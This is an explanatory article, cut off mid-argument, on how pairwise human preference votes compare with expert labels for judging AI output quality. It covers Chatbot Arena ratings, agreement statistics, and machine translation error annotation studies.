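# Pairwise human preferences as a measure of AI output quality, checked against expert labels

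## What a preference vote records and what a gold-standard label records

A pairwise preference is a judgement that one of two outputs for the same input is better, or that they tie. Companies and researchers collect millions of these judgements to compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The results determine the rankings on public leaderboards, and developers also use them to train new models. The older way to measure quality is to check each output against a gold-standard label, a reference judgement that evaluators treat as correct, such as a verified answer or a careful annotation by someone who knows the subject. Preferences cost little to collect and suit almost any task. Gold-standard labels are much more expensive, and for some tasks nobody can write one. Whether preferences can replace gold-standard labels depends on what each measures.

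### Two answers to a medical question

Suppose a parent asks whether an eight-year-old with flu may take aspirin for the fever. One model's answer is four warm, well-ordered paragraphs, with a yes at the top, a dose based on body weight and a tip about taking the tablet with food. The other model's answer is two flat sentences explaining that the child should not take aspirin, because during a viral infection it can trigger Reye's syndrome, a rare illness that damages a child's brain and liver, and that paracetamol is the usual choice instead. The second answer is right and the first is dangerous, but a parent who has never heard of Reye's syndrome could easily prefer the first.

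That parent's vote records which of two answers one person preferred on one occasion. It combines correctness with tone, length and layout, and doesn't show what decided the choice or whether either answer would have satisfied the parent on its own. A gold-standard label applies to one answer at a time. When a paediatrician marks the aspirin advice as wrong, that verdict doesn't depend on the competing answer. But the label doesn't record whether an anxious parent would have trusted the flat answer enough to act on it.

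Evaluators use several kinds of reference, and the aspirin question could carry any of them:

- A verified answer is a known correct response, here "no". Software can often do the checking, which makes this the usual reference for mathematics problems and for programming tasks that come with tests.
- An expert error annotation is a list of the faults a specialist finds in an answer, each with a type and a severity. The warm answer would get a critical error, the flat one perhaps a minor omission for not mentioning when to call a doctor.
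- An expert rubric is a list of criteria that specialists write in advance, such as "warns against aspirin" or "names a safer drug", with points for each.
- An expert preference is a specialist's choice between the two answers. It has the same form as the parent's vote and the same main limit: a doctor who compares two wrong answers still produces a winner.

### Why evaluators turned to comparisons

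Much of what people ask of chatbots, such as writing a condolence letter, has no verified answer. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the voting platform of that name, argues against relying on fixed tests alone. Such tests mostly pose closed questions, which can leak into training data, so a model may have been trained on the questions it is tested on. For many complex tasks, a definitive answer is also hard to establish or does not exist.

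Chiang and colleagues decided against asking people to score answers out of ten because they saw no easy way to hold a large crowd of strangers to one grading standard. One person might give a seven to an answer that another would give a nine. In a comparison, the same person judges both answers in the same mood, so their personal standard affects the result much less.

*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) provides good evidence for this reasoning. It analyses 1,260,967 votes from the same platform, all on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters there can pick a winner, call a tie or declare that both answers are bad. For the same unchanged pair, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, on a mean of 17.1%. The same individuals became harsher over time, so a change in who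 was voting cannot fully explain the rise. Yet in 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner showed no trend.

Chen and colleagues explain the difference with a simple model. Each voter has a threshold of acceptable quality and rejects both answers when even the better one falls below it. If the threshold rises, voters reject both answers more often. Choosing the better of two answers does not require a threshold, so that choice can stay the same when the threshold changes.

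Comparisons are steady partly because they don't record how good either answer is. The same authors estimate that a typical model from August 2024 would have won about 78% of contests against a typical model from May 2023. Over the same period, the platform-wide share of "both are bad" votes went from 19.4% to 20.6%. Someone who saw only the choices would see large progress, but not that voters were still rejecting both answers about as often.

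### From Thurstone to a rating

In 1927 the American psychometrician L. L. Thurstone proposed the law of comparative judgment, a way to measure items by comparing them in pairs. He assumed that a person's impression of an item varies a little from one occasion to the next, and that a person comparing two items picks the one that makes the stronger impression at that moment. How often one item beats the other then gives the distance between them on a scale. Two items that each win half the time sit at the same point, while an item that wins 95% of the time sits far above the other. The method produces a numerical scale without asking judges for numbers, which made it useful for measuring things without a physical unit, such as attitudes.

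Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler version in 1952. Their model gives each item a positive strength p, and the chance that A beats B is p_A/(p_A + p_B). Chess players later adopted a rating scale, the Elo scale, on which strength is 10 raised to the power R/400, where R is the rating. Putting that into Bradley and Terry's expression gives the formula behind most chatbot rankings:

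P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

The same formula can be rearranged to convert a win rate P into a rating gap: R_A − R_B = 400 × log10(P/(1 − P)). A win rate of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1. The base-10 logarithm of 1.5 is 0.176, and 400 times that is about 70 points. A gap of 100 points corresponds to a 64% win rate, and a gap of 400 points to 91%, or odds of ten to one. The 78% in the previous example corresponds to about 220 points. Predictions depend only on the gaps between ratings, so adding 1,000 to every rating would change none of them, and a score of 1,500 doesn't by itself show how good a model is.

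The formula assumes that a single number can represent each model. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds multiply, so A should beat C 69% of the time. Actual votes may not fit this prediction. A might beat C on programming questions and lose to it on poetry, so their order would depend on the mix of prompts. Chiang and colleagues note that the error margins on the ratings remain usable in large samples even if real win rates depart from the formula, provided the analyst calculates them with a robust method. When win rates do depart from it, the ratings are best treated as a summary of the votes, a good one if the departures are small.

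### How Arena collects votes and fits ratings

Arena, the largest application of this method to language models, began in April 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became a company called LMArena and took its present name in January 2026. A visitor types any prompt and receives two answers from anonymous models, side by side. The visitor may continue the conversation before voting, and the site reveals the models' names after the vote. Votes cast after the names are visible do not count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*.

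According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's software typically samples pairs uniformly from the public models, but shows new and leading models more often. A model needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the public list. A program searches for the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. It gives more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs so that uneven sampling does not bias the ratings. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the announcement of the company's open-source code, shows a rating for each model with a 95% confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the votes.

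By January 2024 the platform had collected about 240,000 votes. In June 2026 Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, put the total at more than 82 million votes and 700 million conversations (*$100M in eight months*). Those votes cover images, video and web development as well as text, so any one model's rating is based on far fewer. In the text ranking for the first week of September 2026, which the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 reported in *AI大模型周榜* (2026), Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 ± 5 points from 27,189 votes, followed by Claude Opus 4.6 with 1505 ± 4 points from 72,099 votes.

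Those two intervals overlap, so Arena treats the models as tied. Alongside each rank, it publishes the best and worst rank a model could hold given all the models' intervals. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose lowest plausible score is above its highest plausible score. Under the formula that converts scores to win rates, the two-point gap gives the higher-scoring model a win rate of 50.3%. The top ten models were within 15 points of each other that week, so the formula predicts that the first would win only about 52% of its contests with the tenth.

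### Noise shrinks with more votes and bias does not

Noise is unsystematic variation between judgements, and it averages out as votes accumulate. Bias is a systematic error that pushes judgements in one direction, so it remains even in a large vote total.

The first source of error in a measured win rate is sampling noise. If a model's true win rate is 60% and 1,000 people vote, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/1,000), or about 1.5 percentage points. The 95% interval is 1.96 standard errors each way, or 60% plus or minus 3 percentage points, which corresponds to a lead of 49 to 92 rating points. Halving the interval takes four times as many votes, and 100,000 votes reduce it to plus or minus 0.3 percentage points. This calculation assumes independent votes, but one person's votes all reflect the same quirks, so fifty of them add less information than votes from fifty people.

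Careless voters cause a different kind of error. Suppose 20% of voters click at random while the rest prefer the better model 60% of the time. The measured win rate is then 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 50% = 58%. This shrinks the rating gap from 70 points to 56, and collecting more votes from the same population won't recover the missing 14. The better model still leads, though, so someone who wants to know only the order needs only a larger sample, with about 50% more votes.

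Suppose voters like headings and long answers, and one model gives them plenty of both. On substance alone, it is 30 points worse than its rival and would win about 46% of the votes. Its style adds a constant 100 points, so it leads by 70 points and wins 60% of the time. The confidence interval runs from 57% to 63% with 1,000 votes and from 59.7% to 60.3% with 100,000, so collecting more votes makes the wrong ranking look more certain. An evaluator can't detect this error from the win rate alone and needs something else, such as expert labels on some of the same answers or a statistical adjustment for style of the kind Arena now applies.

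Whether a preference for headings counts as bias depends on how the ranking is used. The preference is relevant to a company that wants to know which chatbot people enjoy using, but it causes error when someone reads the same ranking as a measure of correctness.

### Agreement, and agreement beyond chance

One way to check votes is to have other people judge the same items. Chiang and colleagues did this with 160 randomly selected battles between GPT-4-Turbo, then OpenAI's leading model, and the much smaller Llama-2-13B, and with battles between GPT-4-Turbo and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo. Their two experts saw the prompts and answers without the models' names and checked facts with a search engine, taking three to five minutes per comparison. Raw agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict, was 73% to 83% between Arena voters and individual experts. Between the two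 experts, it was 90% on the Llama battles and 79% on the others.

Such percentages overstate how well judges agree when one side usually wins. Two people who each vote for the famous model nine times out of ten will often agree even if neither reads the outputs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the observed agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, (observed − expected)/(1 − expected). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It also handles any number of judges, missing judgements and graded verdicts such as "slightly better".

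The table shows two invented cases. In each, two judges compare the same 100 pairs of answers and disagree on 20, 10 in each direction.

| Case | Both choose A | Both choose B | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Cohen's kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly matched models | 40 | 40 | 80% | 50% | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Model A far stronger | 80 | 0 | 80% | 82% | −0.11 | −0.11 |

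In the lower row, each judge picks A 90% of the time, so they would agree 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the time by chance. Their actual agreement is slightly lower. Both judges prefer A overall, but they don't agree on which comparisons it loses.

The Arena check resembles the lopsided case. Voters preferred GPT-4-Turbo to Llama-2-13B in 81% of the comparisons, and the first expert did in 89%. If every verdict had named a winner, chance would produce agreement of about 75%, while the observed figure was 72.8%. The same rough calculation gives a kappa of 0.18 between the voters and the second expert, and 0.51 between the two experts. For the GPT-3.5-Turbo battles, it gives 0.20 and 0.42 between the voters and each expert, but only 0.16 between the experts. Ties make these estimates imprecise, and kappa can be low despite frequent agreement when one side nearly always wins. Still, the estimates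 weaken the paper's conclusion that the agreement rates validate the votes, because much of the 73% to 83% agreement comes from everybody noticing that GPT-4-Turbo was the stronger model.

That may be enough for a leaderboard, since a ranking can tolerate mistakes on single items as long as the overall win rate favors the better model, as it did here. The voters gave GPT-4-Turbo a smaller lead over each opponent than either expert did. Careless voting would shrink the lead in this way, but so would a preference for something the weaker models did well.

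### Reliability and validity

Judgements are reliable if they agree, between people or when one person repeats the task, and valid if they measure the intended thing. If ten parents all choose the warm aspirin answer, their votes are perfectly reliable but not a valid measure of medical correctness. Kappa and alpha measure only reliability, so they can be high even when everyone makes the same error.

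Poor reliability limits validity, because when two judges, expert or not, contradict each other about which answer is correct, at least one of them is wrong. On the GPT-3.5-Turbo battles, the voters matched the second expert more often (83%) than the first expert did (79%). Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement between experts to prompts with no right answer, where a reasonable person could defend either choice, and most of the additional disagreement between voters and experts to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. If they are right, the first kind of disagreement would persist however good the experts were, while the second is a failure of validity in the votes. Their experts were Berkeley graduate students, who differed from the voters in the time they spent and the fact-checking they did, more than in professional knowledge of each topic.

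To reduce costs, evaluators increasingly use AI judges, language models that compare or score outputs in place of people. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) describes the practice as a scalable way to approximate human preferences that would otherwise be very expensive to collect. In the Arena check, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 76% to 81% of the time, about as often as the voters did. An AI judge can produce almost any number of verdicts, which removes sampling noise but not bias. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do.

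## Crowd ratings and professional translators in machine translation

Machine translation was the first field to check cheap human judgements of AI output against expert labels on a large scale. Every year since 2006, the organisers of WMT, a competition now called the Conference on Machine Translation, have given competing systems the same texts to translate and asked people to judge the results. At first the judges scored adequacy (how much of the meaning survives) and fluency on five-point scales. From 2008 to 2016 they ranked translations of the same sentence, and in 2017 they switched to scoring each translation from 0 to 100.

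Professional translators cost too much for WMT's large yearly evaluation, so it relied on researchers and crowdworkers. Their ratings were useful while the systems still made obvious mistakes. In 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its system had matched human translators on Chinese–English news, citing bilingual crowdworkers who had scored its output about as highly as a professional's. Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation*, replied that the evidence in favour of crowdworkers came from older and weaker systems. They also objected that the raters had judged sentences in isolation, which hides errors that only the surrounding text reveals, such as a "he" for a woman named two sentences earlier.

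### How MQM scores a sentence

Professional translators can do more than give a score. With Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework that EU-funded projects developed between 2012 and 2018, they list the errors in a translation, and a formula turns the list into a penalty. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, adapted it for general machine translation. In their version, the annotator works through one segment at a time, usually a sentence, with the whole document in view:

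1. Highlight each error in the translation. If there are more than five, highlight the five worst.
2. Assign each error a category: accuracy, fluency, terminology, style or locale (conventions such as the format of names and currencies). Each category has subcategories, such as mistranslation or omission under accuracy.
3. Assign a severity. A major error is a real mistake in meaning or grammar, a minor error is a smaller imperfection, and a neutral mark records a personal opinion.
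4. Add up the penalties. A major error costs 5 points, a minor error 1 and a neutral mark nothing. Minor punctuation errors cost only 0.1, and a segment too garbled to analyse costs 25, the maximum.

Suppose the German source is "Die Ministerin kündigte an, die Gebühr im März abzuschaffen", which means that the minister announced she would abolish the fee in March. A system produces "The minister announced to suspend the fee in March..", with two full stops. An annotator might mark it like this:

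| Highlighted text | Category | Severity | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| suspend | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| announced to | Fluency: grammar | Minor | 1 |
| .. | Fluency: punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |

The total is 6.1, where 0 would be perfect. Most of it comes from "suspend", the one error that a reader who doesn't know German could not detect from the English alone. If a second annotator agrees but a third considers "suspend" a minor slip, the third annotator's total is 2.1 and the average for the segment is 4.8. A system's score is the average over all its segments.

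Freitag and colleagues chose the weights partly for convenience. They tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error and settled on 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. They also dropped the "critical" level that many versions of MQM include, because they expected annotators to struggle to separate it from "major" in general text. That seems reasonable for news, but in a medicine leaflet a wrong dose should clearly count for more than five clumsy phrases.

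### Professionals rescore the 2020 competition

Freitag and colleagues applied this method to translations from WMT's 2020 competition, covering 1,418 segments from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. They chose ten sets of translations for each language pair. Human translators had produced three of the German sets and two of the English ones, and machines had produced the rest. For one of the German sets, linguists had reworded an existing translation as heavily as they could, using synonyms and different sentence structures.

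The study compares four sets of human judgements. WMT's own judges had scored the translations from 0 to 100 in 2020. The English–German judges were a mix of researchers and translators, and the Chinese–English judges were crowdworkers who compared each output with a human translation instead of the Chinese original. Freitag and colleagues then collected new scores on a scale from 0 to 6 from crowdworkers and from six professional translators per language pair. These two groups differ mainly in expertise, although each segment had one crowd rating and three professional ones. Another six professionals per pair used MQM, marking errors in the translations instead of rating them from 0 to 6.

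| Judges and method | Places of the three human English–German translations (the reworded one last) | Places of the human Chinese–English translations |
|---|---|---|
| WMT 2020, scores from 0 to 100 | 1, 4, 10 | 9 (only one scored, among nine) |
| Crowdworkers, scores from 0 to 6 | 1, 2, 5 | 2, 7 |
| Professionals, scores from 0 to 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Professionals, MQM | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2 |

Both professional groups ranked every human translation above every machine translation. The margin was wide under MQM, where the human English–German translations had average penalties of 0.75, 0.91 and 1.41, compared with 2.02 for the best machine. For Chinese–English, the human penalties were 3.43 and 3.62, compared with 5.03 for the best machine. WMT's judges had placed one human translation last in each language pair. Across all systems, the WMT ranking correlated weakly with the MQM ranking for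 English–German and negatively for Chinese–English.

The crowdworkers who used the 0–6 scale did better in some respects. In the published rankings, they ordered only 2 of the 21 pairs of English–German systems differently from MQM. For Chinese–English, where the systems were closer in quality, they disagreed with MQM on 12 of 28 pairs, and all 12 were pairs of systems from the top six. Crowdworkers could apparently rank systems that differed clearly in quality, but not those that were nearly level. This is a serious limitation for competitions, where the top systems are usually close in quality.

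On the 0–6 scale, crowdworkers gave the best human English–German translation 5.31 and professionals gave it 5.16, but crowdworkers gave the best machine translation 5.11 and professionals gave it only 3.95. It is more likely that the crowdworkers missed errors, mostly in the translations that had more of them, than that they clicked at random. Random clicking would have pulled every score towards the middle of the scale, and the crowd's scores for machines were well above both the middle and the professionals' scores. More ratings from the same crowd would not have corrected this bias.

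The reworded German translation points to another bias. Freitag and colleagues infer that crowdworkers prefer literal translations, which are easy to check phrase by phrase against the source, and mark down correct translations that are worded more freely. MQM annotators must highlight an error before deducting anything, which protects unusual but correct wording. Yet WMT's mixed panel of researchers and translators ranked this translation last, while the crowdworkers on the 0–6 scale ranked it fifth. Expertise did not prevent the mistake, at least when raters only had to give a number.

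### How far to trust the professionals

A separate group of professionals, using a different method, ranked the systems in nearly the same order as the MQM scores, which Freitag and colleagues treat as a "platinum standard". This is the best reply to the objection that choosing MQM as the standard decides the result in advance. The two professional groups agreed less on individual segments, with a correlation of about 0.5, so the ranking of systems is much more reliable than the rating of any one sentence.

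The MQM annotators also differed in strictness. For Chinese–English, the harshest of the six gave an average penalty of 6.27 and the most lenient gave 3.50, a larger gap than the one between the human translators and the best machine. This had little effect on the comparison because each annotator judged all ten translations of the documents they handled, so a strict annotator was strict with every system. Freitag and colleagues estimate that coming close to the ranking from the full data takes about 950 ratings per system for English–German and about 3,700 for Chinese–English.

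The new labels also changed the evaluation of automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations, typically by comparing them with a human reference. Researchers judge a metric by how closely its ranking of systems matches a human ranking. They measure this with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for an identical order and 0 for no relationship. For English–German, the metrics' average tau was 0.44 with WMT's human scores and 0.64 with MQM. For Chinese–English, it was 0.31 and 0.44. Almost every metric matched the MQM ranking better, so researchers who relied on WMT's scores could have rejected a good metric because the human labels were poor.

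These correlations cover only machine translations. When Freitag and colleagues added the human translations, the average tau with MQM fell to 0.12 and 0.16 because the metrics, like the crowd, underrated the human translations. The metrics were still better than the crowd at ranking the machine systems. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) cites the study as a precedent for a similar disagreement between experts and crowdworkers who rated summaries.

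### The same professionals in three formats

None of the four methods in the 2021 study was a pairwise preference, so its results concern who judges and whether they mark errors. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, tested the format while keeping the people constant. Professional translators, 8 for Chinese–English and 10 for English–German, judged news translations from WMT's 2023 competition in three ways:

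- In pointwise MQM, they saw one translation at a time and marked its errors.
- In side-by-side MQM, they saw two translations of the same text and marked the errors in both.
- In side-by-side ranking, they saw two translations and chose the better one on a five-point scale from "much better" on one side to "much better" on the other, without marking anything.

The same three annotators judged each translation in all three formats. The data cover 377 Chinese–English segments and 104 English–German ones, with five pairs of systems per language pair. Song and colleagues deliberately chose systems of similar quality, which makes agreement harder. They excluded the segments of one Chinese–English annotator who marked far more errors than the others, which left 220 segments.

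To compare the formats, the researchers converted every judgement into one of three options: the first translation is better, the second is better, or the two tie. Under MQM, the translation with the lower penalty counted as better. They then calculated Krippendorff's alpha to measure agreement beyond chance.

| Format | Alpha, English–German | Alpha, Chinese–English | Ties, English–German | Ties, Chinese–English |
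|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise MQM | 0.23 | 0.22 | 7% | 7% |
| Side-by-side MQM | 0.36 | 0.25 | 12% | 17% |
| Side-by-side ranking | 0.24 | 0.24 | 16% | 19% |

Comparison helped most when annotators also marked errors. For English–German, alpha was 0.23 when translators marked errors in each translation separately, 0.36 when they marked errors in two translations side by side, and 0.24 when they compared the two without marking errors. The Chinese–English alphas had the same order, but the differences were small. A bare preference from a professional translator was therefore hardly more reproducible than a comparison of two separately marked translations. This weakens the usual argument for preferences, that people are more consistent when they compare. All six alphas are low, even though the judges were professionals who regularly do this work.

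Song and colleagues suggest that marking errors gives raters a concrete basis for their verdict, whereas raters who only choose must weigh accuracy against style in their heads, and different people will do this differently. They also suggest that long passages may make the weighing harder. In both side-by-side formats, agreement was highest on the shortest segments.

Side-by-side MQM also made error marking more consistent. When two systems make the same mistake, an annotator should highlight it in both translations. In pointwise MQM, annotators did so for only 27% of shared errors in Chinese–English and 45% in English–German. With the translations side by side, the figures rose to 68% and 79%. Marking a shared error in only one translation creates a false difference between the systems, which helps to explain why pointwise MQM produced so few ties.

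Part of the improvement may come from practice, since the annotators did the side-by-side work in 2024, a year after the pointwise work. Consistency also rose by 18 to 20 percentage points between translations that had never appeared on the same screen. Song and colleagues suggest that comparing translations sharpened the annotators' general standards, but the extra year of practice could have had the same effect.

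The format affected comparisons of single segments much more than comparisons of whole systems. The same people judged the same translations in both formats, but their pointwise MQM scores and side-by-side rankings agreed on only about 55% of segment pairs. For whole systems, the same system came out ahead in all three formats in nine of the ten pairs, and in the tenth the lead under ranking was well within the range of chance. Ranking also cost about a third less than MQM, which makes it attractive when an evaluator needs only the order of the systems.

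Song and colleagues warn that ranking without error marks can miss subtle differences because it produces so many ties. Their results only partly support this. At the 5% significance level, ranking separated eight of the ten pairs of systems, while each MQM format separated six. The additional differences could be real, or they could reflect a taste the annotators shared, such as for a certain sentence length. An evaluator cannot tell which from preferences alone.

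### WMT's methods in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 WMT used MQM for only two of its 16 language pairs, English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese. For the rest it used a cheaper related method, Error Span Annotation (ESA). An ESA annotator highlights errors and labels them minor or major, but doesn't categorize them, then scores the segment from 0 to 100. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, expect this score to be more robust than one given without marking errors, because the annotator has the errors in mind. Unlike the anonymous crowd of 2020, the 2025 annotators were professional translators for several language pairs, and linguists, students or a screened group of online workers for others.

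The correlation between annotators who scored the same control segments still ranged from 0.17 for English–Maasai to 0.96 for English–Egyptian Arabic, and was only 0.23 for English–Chinese. Neither the time annotators took nor the number of errors they marked predicted how closely they agreed.

Human translations had dominated in the 2021 study, but here they reached the top group in only 6 of the 15 language pairs that had them. Systems had improved greatly, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among the machines in 14 of the 16 pairs. But Kocmi and colleagues note that WMT's human translations contain errors and do not get the editing that a published translation would. A professional's translation is therefore a weaker reference than a professional's careful annotation of errors.

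The 2025 results also exposed a weakness in automatic metrics. WMT used these metrics to choose which systems human judges would see, and the metrics ranked one system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, first in every evaluated language pair except English–Bhojpuri. Human judges usually placed it lower. For Egyptian Arabic, they gave it 3.2 points out of 100 and the human translation 78.5. Its developers had trained it with the same kind of metrics, which probably explains much of the disagreement between metrics and judges. A metric that outperforms crowdworkers on ordinary systems can still be unreliable for systems optimised for it.

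WMT changed both parts of this process in 2026. In March, Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task* that people would evaluate all the systems, with no preselection by metrics, and that the organisers were preparing a new contrastive protocol. WMT (2026) specified a contrastive form of ESA, in which annotators see several translations of the same text on one screen, mark the errors in each and score each one separately. It combines comparison with error marking, as did the method that worked best for Song and colleagues.

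Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, several of whom help to organise WMT, tested the protocol in *Contrastive ESA* (2026) with professional translators on 97 English–Japanese segments. They compared screens with one, two, three and four translations. With three on a screen, the average time per segment fell 31%, from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds. Annotators need to read the source only once, and finding an error in one translation helps them notice the same error in the next. The average difference between two annotators' scores fell from 20 to 17 points on the 100-point scale.

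Showing annotators three or four translations at once did not make them more consistent when they scored the same translation twice. They also marked fewer errors, 1.5 per segment instead of 1.9, so some of the time saved may come from less thorough work. The human translation ranked fifth of ten when annotators saw one translation at a time and third when they saw three or four. WMT's own 2025 evaluation had ranked it first for this language pair.

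Zouhar and colleagues kept the 0–100 score because systems can then be ranked simply by averaging their scores. With preferences alone, a system that has been compared only with strong systems looks worse than it is, and the analyst needs something like the Bradley–Terry model to correct for this. The difference matters for WMT because its organisers planned to collect fewer and fewer judgements of the weaker systems as the evaluation went on, to spend more of the budget on close comparisons between the best systems.

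However, a translation's score fell by about half a point on average when a stronger one appeared on the same screen. In the test, random grouping spread this penalty across the systems. If weak systems appear less and less often, the leading ones will increasingly be shown together, and the penalty could fall more heavily on them. Half a point is small compared with most of the gaps between systems in the test, but the two best systems were less than one point apart.

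## The same answers judged by experts and by crowdworkers

People can settle many disputes about a translation by checking the source text. Chatbot answers often have no such reference, so experts and crowdworkers may disagree about them because of taste as well as error. Measuring the disagreement requires both groups to judge the same outputs, and few datasets allow that because most projects hire only one group or merge everyone's labels before releasing them. Narayanan audited 13 datasets that researchers use to validate AI judges, and only SummEval, a collection of scored news summaries, met every requirement for comparing two groups item by item. Two sets of pairwise preferences, MultiPref and the human votes of MT-Bench, allow a rougher comparison.

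### Who the judges were

MultiPref contains 10,461 comparisons between answers from six models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison on a five-point scale, from clearly preferring answer A to clearly preferring answer B, with a tie in the middle. According to *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), all 189 judges came from the recruitment site Prolific, and the project chose its experts by their education. This standard is looser than the one in the translation studies, whose experts were professional translators.

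MT-Bench is a test of 80 two-part questions in eight categories, from creative writing to mathematics. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) had six models answer the questions and collected about 3,000 votes from 58 recruited judges. They call these judges experts, but most were graduate students who voted on a random selection of questions, so they may have judged answers outside their fields. The researchers also voted on some of the same answers. MT-Bench is useful here because neither group was made up of crowdworkers, so any gap between the two must come from something other than a contrast between experts and laypeople.

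| Two judges on the same MT-Bench answers | Agreement with ties included (first / second question) | Agreement with ties excluded (first / second question) |
|---|---|---|
| Two recruited experts | 63% / 67% | 81% / 82% |
| One author and one recruited expert | 65% / 68% | 83% / 86% |
| Two judges voting at random | 33% | 50% |

Zheng and colleagues emphasise the figures above 80%. These exclude every pair of votes in which either judge called a tie, about a third of the pairs between recruited experts. Excluding ties also raises the level of agreement expected by chance. For the first question, agreement among the recruited experts was 45% of the way from random to perfect with ties included, and 62% without them. The authors agreed with the recruited experts slightly more often than the recruited experts agreed with one another, so there is no sign here that the two groups applied systematically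 different standards.

### How often the verdicts differ

In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) uses both datasets to examine how much the choice of judges affects the result. With only two judges per group, a majority exists only when they agree. The two experts on a MultiPref item disagreed 50.1% of the time, which contradicts the assumption of MultiPref's creators that judges within a group do not vary.

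Jha's main analysis avoids the problem by keeping only the 2,885 items on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. Experts and crowdworkers gave different labels on 23.6% of these items. They named opposite winners on 9.2% of the items (about 265), and in the other disagreements one group called a tie and the other named a winner. On MT-Bench, the authors and the recruited experts gave different labels on 30.5% of 246 comparable items and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

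Much of the disagreement between experts and crowdworkers could arise without any difference between the groups. Suppose that, for every pair of answers, 67% of people in a single population would pick one answer, 15% would pick the other and 18% would call a tie. Two people from this population would disagree about half the time, as MultiPref's experts do. If we drew two pairs of people at random and kept only the items on which the members of each pair agreed, the two pairs would still give different labels on about 20% of those items and name opposite winners on about 8%. The observed 23.6% and 9.2% are only a little higher. The MT-Bench result also fits this explanation, since two groups of mostly academic judges differed about as much as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers did.

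The shift in overall win rates is better evidence of a real difference between the groups. When Jha replaced the expert labels with crowd labels, the six models' win rates changed by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. With roughly 3,500 comparisons per model, random disagreement alone would produce a standard deviation of about one point, so the groups seem to favour slightly different models. The effect is small, and the rule for resolving split pairs may account for some of it.

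Zhang and colleagues looked at why MultiPref's judges disagree, without separating experts from crowdworkers. On 39% of the comparisons, at least two of the four judges preferred opposite answers and at least one had a strong preference. The researchers read a sample of these cases and assigned causes, often more than one per case. Differences over how much detail an answer should contain appeared in 38% of the sample, ambiguous requests in 20%, and errors in the answers in only 14%. Expertise can't settle some of these disagreements. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the judges had to choose between 356 words of considerations and a 53-word reply that it depends on the person.

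These causes may also explain why disagreement did not fall when one model was much stronger. Counting items with split pairs, Jha found that expert and crowd labels differed on about half the items, whether the two models were close in overall quality or far apart. Even a strong model can write an answer that some readers find too long and others find just right.

### Why the rankings matched anyway

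Despite this disagreement, the expert labels and the crowd labels put MultiPref's six models in the same order. On MT-Bench, the authors and the recruited experts also ranked six models in the same order.

When a crowd reverses some of the experts' verdicts, a model's win rate changes only by the difference between the wins it loses and the wins it gains. Suppose experts compare models X and Y on 1,000 prompts and prefer X on 600. If a crowd reverses 10% of the verdicts at random, X loses 60 wins and gains 40 on average, which leaves it with 580 and lowers its win rate by only two percentage points. If the crowd prefers Y's style, X could lose 80 wins and gain only 20 from the same number of reversals, leaving it with 540. Even if all 100 reversals went against X, the two models would tie.

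Crowdworkers and experts can often disagree about individual prompts and still rank two models the same way, if the disagreements roughly balance or one model is far enough ahead. But a model that experts prefer on only 51 of 100 prompts would fall behind if crowdworkers reversed 15 of those preferences and 4 of the others.

In the Arena check by Chiang and colleagues, the voters and both graduate students who relabelled the votes put GPT-4-Turbo far ahead of Llama-2-13B and GPT-3.5-Turbo, but they disagreed about the much smaller gap between those two. GPT-4-Turbo won a smaller share of its battles against GPT-3.5-Turbo than against Llama according to the voters (76% and 81%) and the first student (83% and 89%), which implies that GPT-3.5-Turbo was the better of the two. The second student's labels imply the opposite (89% and 87%). With 160 battles per pair, a difference of that size is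 well within chance, so the check could not have ordered the weaker models reliably, whoever did the judging.

### From six models to ten

Jha argues that the identical rankings on MultiPref are weak evidence of stability, because six models leave few opportunities for a swap. The argument starts from the measured shift in win rates and takes four steps:

1. Changing the group of judges moves each model's win rate by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.9 points.
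2. Two neighbours in the ranking swap places if the difference between their shifts exceeds the gap between them. If the shifts are independent, the standard deviation of that difference is √2 times that of a single shift, or about 2.6 points (the 1.9 is rounded up).
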